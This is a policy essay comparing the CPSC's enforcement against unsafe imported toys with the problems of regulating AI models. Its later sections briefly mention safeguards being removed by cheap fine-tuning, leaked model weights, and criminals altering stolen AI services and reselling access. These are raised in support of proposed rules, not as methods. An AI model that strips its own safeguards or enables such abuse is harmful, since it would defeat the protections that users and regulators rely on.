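### Missing and false certificates

In a 2018 study, the CPSC found that shipments without a certificate were five times more likely to violate its rules, including those on lead and phthalates. A missing certificate is therefore a useful warning sign, but under the old system investigators usually learned of it only after they had stopped a shipment. While they waited for the documents, customs sometimes had to release the goods to free up storage space.

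A false certificate is harder to spot, because an investigator at the port can't easily tell whether the laboratory it names tested the toy. Some accepted laboratories have also issued false reports, so even a genuine laboratory document is not proof that the toy passed. The CPSC has asked the public for information about counterfeit safety marks. According to its *US Consumer Product Safety Commission Launches Crackdown on Fake Safety Labels*, the agency is also examining whether the marks are part of wider schemes that involve falsified testing.

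### Low-value parcels

Until August 29, 2025, a parcel worth less than $800 could enter the United States duty-free and without a tariff code. Toys in these parcels still had to meet every safety rule, but the CPSC often had too little information to identify them. The average parcel of children's products was worth about $14.50 ($1.99 billion divided by 137 million parcels), so an investigator could spend as long on a single toy as on the first box of a large container.

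An executive order ended the duty-free exemption for these parcels, and Congress has repealed the exemption's legal basis from July 2027. Parcels that do not come by mail now need a standard customs entry, which should give the CPSC more information. GAO found the situation less clear for parcels sent by mail.

The change will have a limited effect. Investigators told GAO that importers often give tariff codes that are too broad or wrong, and there are too few inspectors to open a meaningful share of 137 million parcels. But if the extra cost leads sellers to send toys in bulk to American warehouses, each inspection will cover more toys.

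### Two toys sold online

Two recalls from 2026 show how much enforcement depends on where the importer is. CPSC describes them in *Montessori Baby Toy Sets Recalled Due to Risk of Serious Injury* and *SHEIN Distribution Corporation Recalls Baby Rattle and Teether Toy Sets*.

| | Chillife baby toy set | Shein rattle and teether set |
|---|---|---|
| Where and when sold | Amazon, July 2023 to April 2026 | Shein's US site, November 2025 to July 2026 |
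| Price | About $27 | About $10 |
| Units | About 20,134 | About 2,657 |
| Violation | Silicone strings that can lodge in a child's throat | Knobs that come off and could choke a child |
| Reported incidents | Four children choked, but none needed medical attention | None |
| Importer | A company in China | A company in Los Angeles |
| How to reach the seller | Email | Telephone, email or website |

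Both toys came from China and broke rules that an accepted laboratory should have tested them against. The recall notices do not show whether one did. The Shein set went on sale after duty-free treatment had ended, so ending that treatment was not enough to keep the set off the market.

Port inspection was also unlikely to stop the Chillife set. If the importer brought in its 20,134 sets in 20 bulk shipments, each with a 2% chance of being examined, the chance that investigators would open at least one was about a third (1 − 0.98²⁰). A chemical scan would not have revealed that the strings were too long.

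The CPSC can take Shein's Los Angeles company to an American court, but it would have much more trouble collecting a fine from a company in Shenzhen that has no assets in the United States. Chillife's customers also depend on that company for their refunds. It offers $5.40, a fifth of the price, to buyers who cut up the dangerous toy and email a photograph of it.

### Penalties that stop at the border

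The 2008 Act raised the maximum civil penalty for a related series of violations to $15 million, adjusted for inflation, so the CPSC can now seek far more than the $2.3 million Mattel paid in 2009. The CPSC reports imposing $38.4 million in civil penalties and restitution in 2025.

The agency also worked with the Justice Department on its first criminal sentences under the Consumer Product Safety Act. The CPSC (2025) reports that executives who failed to report a deadly defect received a combined nearly 80 months in prison. Another company pleaded guilty to failing to report dangerous portable air conditioners, which the CPSC linked to more than 40 fires and one death.

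Prison is a much stronger deterrent than a fine that a company can treat as a business expense. But neither case involved toys, and prosecutors could reach the executives because they worked for the American subsidiary of a Chinese electronics firm. A seller who has never left China has less to fear.

The CPSC depends heavily on takedown notices to act against overseas sellers, telling online marketplaces to remove illegal or recalled products. It issued more than 88,250 notices in 2025, about 50% more than the year before. These notices can stop sales quickly, but they don't recover toys that children already have, and a seller can list the same toy again under another name.

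Feldman (2026), in *Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman of the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission*, told the toy industry that Chinese goods make up a third of the consumer imports under the agency's jurisdiction but more than three-quarters of the violations it finds. The CPSC deliberately targets Chinese shipments, which may explain part of this gap, but the gap is still large. Online sales are also important, since almost 92% of the Chinese products recalled in the first months of 2025 had links to online platforms.

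### The case against Amazon

If the CPSC can't reach a seller, it can try to hold the marketplace responsible. In 2021 it began a case against Amazon over more than 400,000 products that other companies had sold through Fulfillment by Amazon, a program in which Amazon stores and ships sellers' goods. The products were carbon monoxide detectors, hair dryers and children's sleepwear, but toy sellers use the same program.

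The case depended on whether Amazon was a "distributor" under the Consumer Product Safety Act. In July 2024 the CPSC unanimously decided that it was, and that it was therefore legally responsible for recalling the products. The agency issued its final order in January 2025, and Amazon sued two months later.

In its complaint, Amazon (2025) argued that it only provided logistics. It also objected that the agency had sued one company instead of clarifying the law or writing a general rule. The second objection has some merit, because a rule would have made every marketplace's obligations clear. The two sides also disagreed about whether Amazon's earlier notices and refunds were enough, according to Product Safety Letter's *Amazon-CPSC Settlement Pushed Back to at Least April* (2026).

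Settlement talks began in December 2025 but did not end the case. On November 24, 2026, a federal court in Maryland dismissed Amazon's challenge to the CPSC, as the agency announced the next day. According to Morningstar's *Judge Dismisses Amazon Challenge to Consumer Product Safety Commission Orders* (2026), Amazon said it had already carried out many of the remedies and was "reviewing our options", so it may still appeal.

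If the ruling stands, a company in Amazon's position will have to deal with a dangerous product even when the seller has disappeared. But the case was about goods that Amazon stored and shipped, so a marketplace that only lists products could still argue that it is not a distributor. Recalls also can't replace testing, because they happen after the toys have been sold. And the CPSC took more than five years to get this ruling against a company it could easily find.

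### Electronic filing

Since July 8, 2026, most importers have had to file certificate data electronically before their products enter US commerce. The CPSC spent more than a decade developing the system (CPSC, 2026). The requirement creates no new testing duties and does not apply to domestic manufacturers. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Electronic Filing of Compliance Certificate Data Mandated* explains that it covers low-value parcels.

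An importer that regularly brings in the same toy can store its certificate in a CPSC registry instead of refiling the data each time. The customs system can't process certificate data for goods sent by mail. Product Law Perspective's *New CPSC eFiling Requirement* (2026) says the importer must instead enter that data in the registry before the parcel arrives. Foreign trade zones, which are secure areas that count as outside US customs territory, have until January 8, 2027 to comply.

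Electronic filing should greatly improve targeting. The CPSC plans to add the certificate data to its risk scores, so an investigator could look for a particular toy or laboratory, not just a broad tariff code. A missing certificate can also raise suspicion before the goods arrive.

Enforcement of the filing requirement is less certain. According to the law firm Covington (2026), an importer that leaves out data should expect a warning message and may face more scrutiny, a milder response than turning the shipment away. In January 2026, GAO found that the CPSC had no documented plan for dealing with importers that did not file or filed inaccurate data. Officials said they would have one by July.

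Missing certificates may also become a less useful warning sign. Before July 2026, a careless importer might have had no certificate, but a dishonest one now has a reason to invent the data. A better check would be to require laboratories to file their results directly with the CPSC, whose software could then flag any certificate that did not match a laboratory's record. This would catch importers that had never paid for a test, though not dishonest laboratories.

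### Whether the CPSC is getting stronger or weaker

Feldman says the agency has returned to its main job. In 2025 it issued 542 recalls and safety warnings, the most in its history, and the recalls covered 26 million products. It increased the number of port inspectors by 12% and screened roughly 70,000 products, about 10% more than in 2024. In the first seven months of the year, it asked customs to seize more than 750,000 units, including hundreds of thousands of lead-contaminated toys, clothes and nursery products.

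The CPSC (2026) describes the 542 recalls and warnings as a 32% increase over the previous year, but its earlier count of 369 for 2024 would make the increase 47%. The 70,000 screenings would be only about 0.05% of the shipments of children's products that arrived in fiscal 2024.

By contrast, Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken* warns that unsafe products are flooding the market. It reports that former staff fear the federal product safety agency is weaker than ever after more than a year of cuts. In CBS News' *A mom pushed for a toy regulation after her baby died*, two former commissioners said consumers were suffering the consequences. Scripps News covered the Consumer Reports investigation on November 23 in *Consumer Reports sounds alarm over federal product safety watchdog* (2026).

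The staffing figures support the critics. The CPSC had about 545 employees in fiscal 2024 and its 2026 budget request asked for 459, or 16% fewer, according to Mondaq's *CPSC Notification Requirements, Recalls, and Recent Enforcement Actions*. The same request proposed closing the CPSC as an independent agency and moving its work to the Department of Health and Human Services. Consumer Reports' *CPSC Budget Request Would Eliminate Agency, Jeopardize Public Safety* opposed the proposal. In 2026, 139 organizations and other stakeholders asked Congress to keep the agency independent, according to the National Consumers League's *139 Stakeholders Urge Congress to Protect the Consumer Product Safety Commission*.

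The commission itself has shrunk even more. Consumer Reports' *Statement on Supreme Court Decision to Allow Firing of CPSC Commissioners* describes the 2025 decision that let the administration remove commissioners while their legal challenges continued. Feldman has run the agency as its only commissioner since August 22, 2025. The White House nominated someone for a vacant seat that October, according to Product Safety Letter, but in March 2026 the commission still had one member.

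Feldman argues that the commission's work can continue because the law lets it delegate almost all its powers to the chairman and staff. A single commissioner can also decide quickly. But no other commissioner can outvote him or publish a dissent, as Nord did in 2011. In March 2026, the one-member commission dropped the agency's long-running case against Leachco, the maker of an infant lounger, without deciding who was right, according to Mondaq's *CPSC Pivots in the Name of Pragmatism*. The commission may have had good reasons, but such a decision is more convincing when several people have had to agree.

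Both accounts could be partly right. The CPSC can put more inspectors at ports while cutting its total staff, and recalls would then rise even if other work suffered, including its overdue reviews of the lead limits and its search for dishonest laboratories. That work is easy to cut because neglecting it does not show up in a yearly count of recalls.

### AI models that nobody can recall

A recall can't work for an AI model if people can download its weights, the numbers that training produces and the model needs to run. Anyone who keeps a copy can make more.

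Even large models are easy to copy. A model with a trillion weights, stored at half a byte each, takes up about 500 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. Restricting access may not keep the weights secret for long. In February 2023 Meta released its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted the weights online.

A regulator could order a platform such as Hugging Face to remove a dangerous model, much as the CPSC sends takedown notices to Amazon. This would stop casual users from finding the model, but anyone who already had a copy could still use it or upload a modified version under another name. Safeguards would offer little protection, because fine-tuning can remove them cheaply, as the ten-example experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo showed.

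Almost all useful enforcement for downloadable models has to happen before release. A regulator would have some warning, because these models have usually been several months behind the best closed ones. Once a closed model crossed a danger threshold, the regulator could require every developer planning to release the weights of a similarly capable model to run the same tests first.

### Foreign developers and resold access

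Enforcing rules against an AI developer abroad can be as hard as enforcing them against a toy seller in Shenzhen. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese developer DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. The company had told the authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The order affected DeepSeek's own service, but people in Italy could still download the weights of its R1 model.

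Toy law makes the importer responsible for toys made abroad. An AI law could do the same with the first domestic company that offers a foreign model to customers, such as a cloud provider or an app developer. That company would have to get the model evaluated or show that somebody else had. This would cover most ordinary business use, but not use by people who download the weights and run them at home.

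The law should also say which companies count as distributors. Amazon and the CPSC argued for five years over that word because Congress had defined it long before online marketplaces existed. An AI law could avoid a similar dispute by naming cloud providers, app stores and sites that host model weights, and by giving each specific duties. A site that hosts huge numbers of models could not evaluate them all, but it could check whether the most capable ones had a valid evaluation and remove those that did not.

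Unapproved people can use a model through resold access even if it never leaves the developer's computers. In 2025 Microsoft described a group that had used stolen customer credentials to get into AI services, changed what the services would do and sold access to others. A customer with a legitimate account could also resell access, which would undermine Anthropic's vetting of the organizations that use Mythos 5.1.

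Developers can see how each account uses the model. A rule could require them to verify customers who want access to dangerous abilities, look for signs of resale and close the accounts of customers who break the terms. As with banned toy sellers, some of these customers would come back under other names, so developers would also need to share information about them.

### Depending on what companies disclose

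A CPSC investigator can open a shipping container without the importer's help, but an AI regulator can't examine a closed model unless the developer provides access.

The CPSC relies partly on companies' reports, but it can also buy toys to test, inspect shipments at ports and read hospital records. An AI regulator would need its own sources of information, such as a right to inspect developers' logs without notice and a confidential channel for employees. California's SB 53 already protects some employees who report serious risks.

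The penalty for hiding a problem also has to be large enough to deter companies. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. The CPSC's criminal cases suggest a better deterrent, because the executives themselves went to prison for failing to report a defect. For AI, prison should be a penalty only for deliberate concealment, because staff who risked it for honest mistakes would have a reason to avoid looking for problems.

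### Why AI is easier to police in some ways

The CPSC can examine only a tiny share of toy shipments, whereas an AI regulator could examine every frontier model. Suppose five developers each release ten models a year, and each evaluation takes 20 people eight weeks. That comes to 8,000 person-weeks, or about 175 full-time evaluators. The CPSC's reduced staffing request for 2026 was more than twice that. Good evaluators would be harder to find and more expensive than port inspectors, but the number of models is manageable.

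A closed model is also much easier to withdraw than a toy. The developer can switch it off or restrict it for every customer at once, without sending out recall notices or asking owners to destroy anything. Withdrawal can't undo what people have already done with the model, but a regulator would not have to estimate how many copies were still in use.

Training a frontier model is also hard to hide. Suppose each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and does useful work 40% of the time. To perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, a developer would need about 32,000 chips in a large data center with a very large electricity supply. Only a limited number of sites can support this, so a regulator could require their owners to report large training runs, then check the reports against records of chip sales and power use.

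This advantage may not last. If algorithms keep becoming six times more efficient each year, a developer could match that model two years later with about 900 of those chips. Far more companies could afford that many, and so few would be much harder for a regulator to notice. Regulators should therefore set up reporting by data centers while the most capable models still need large ones.
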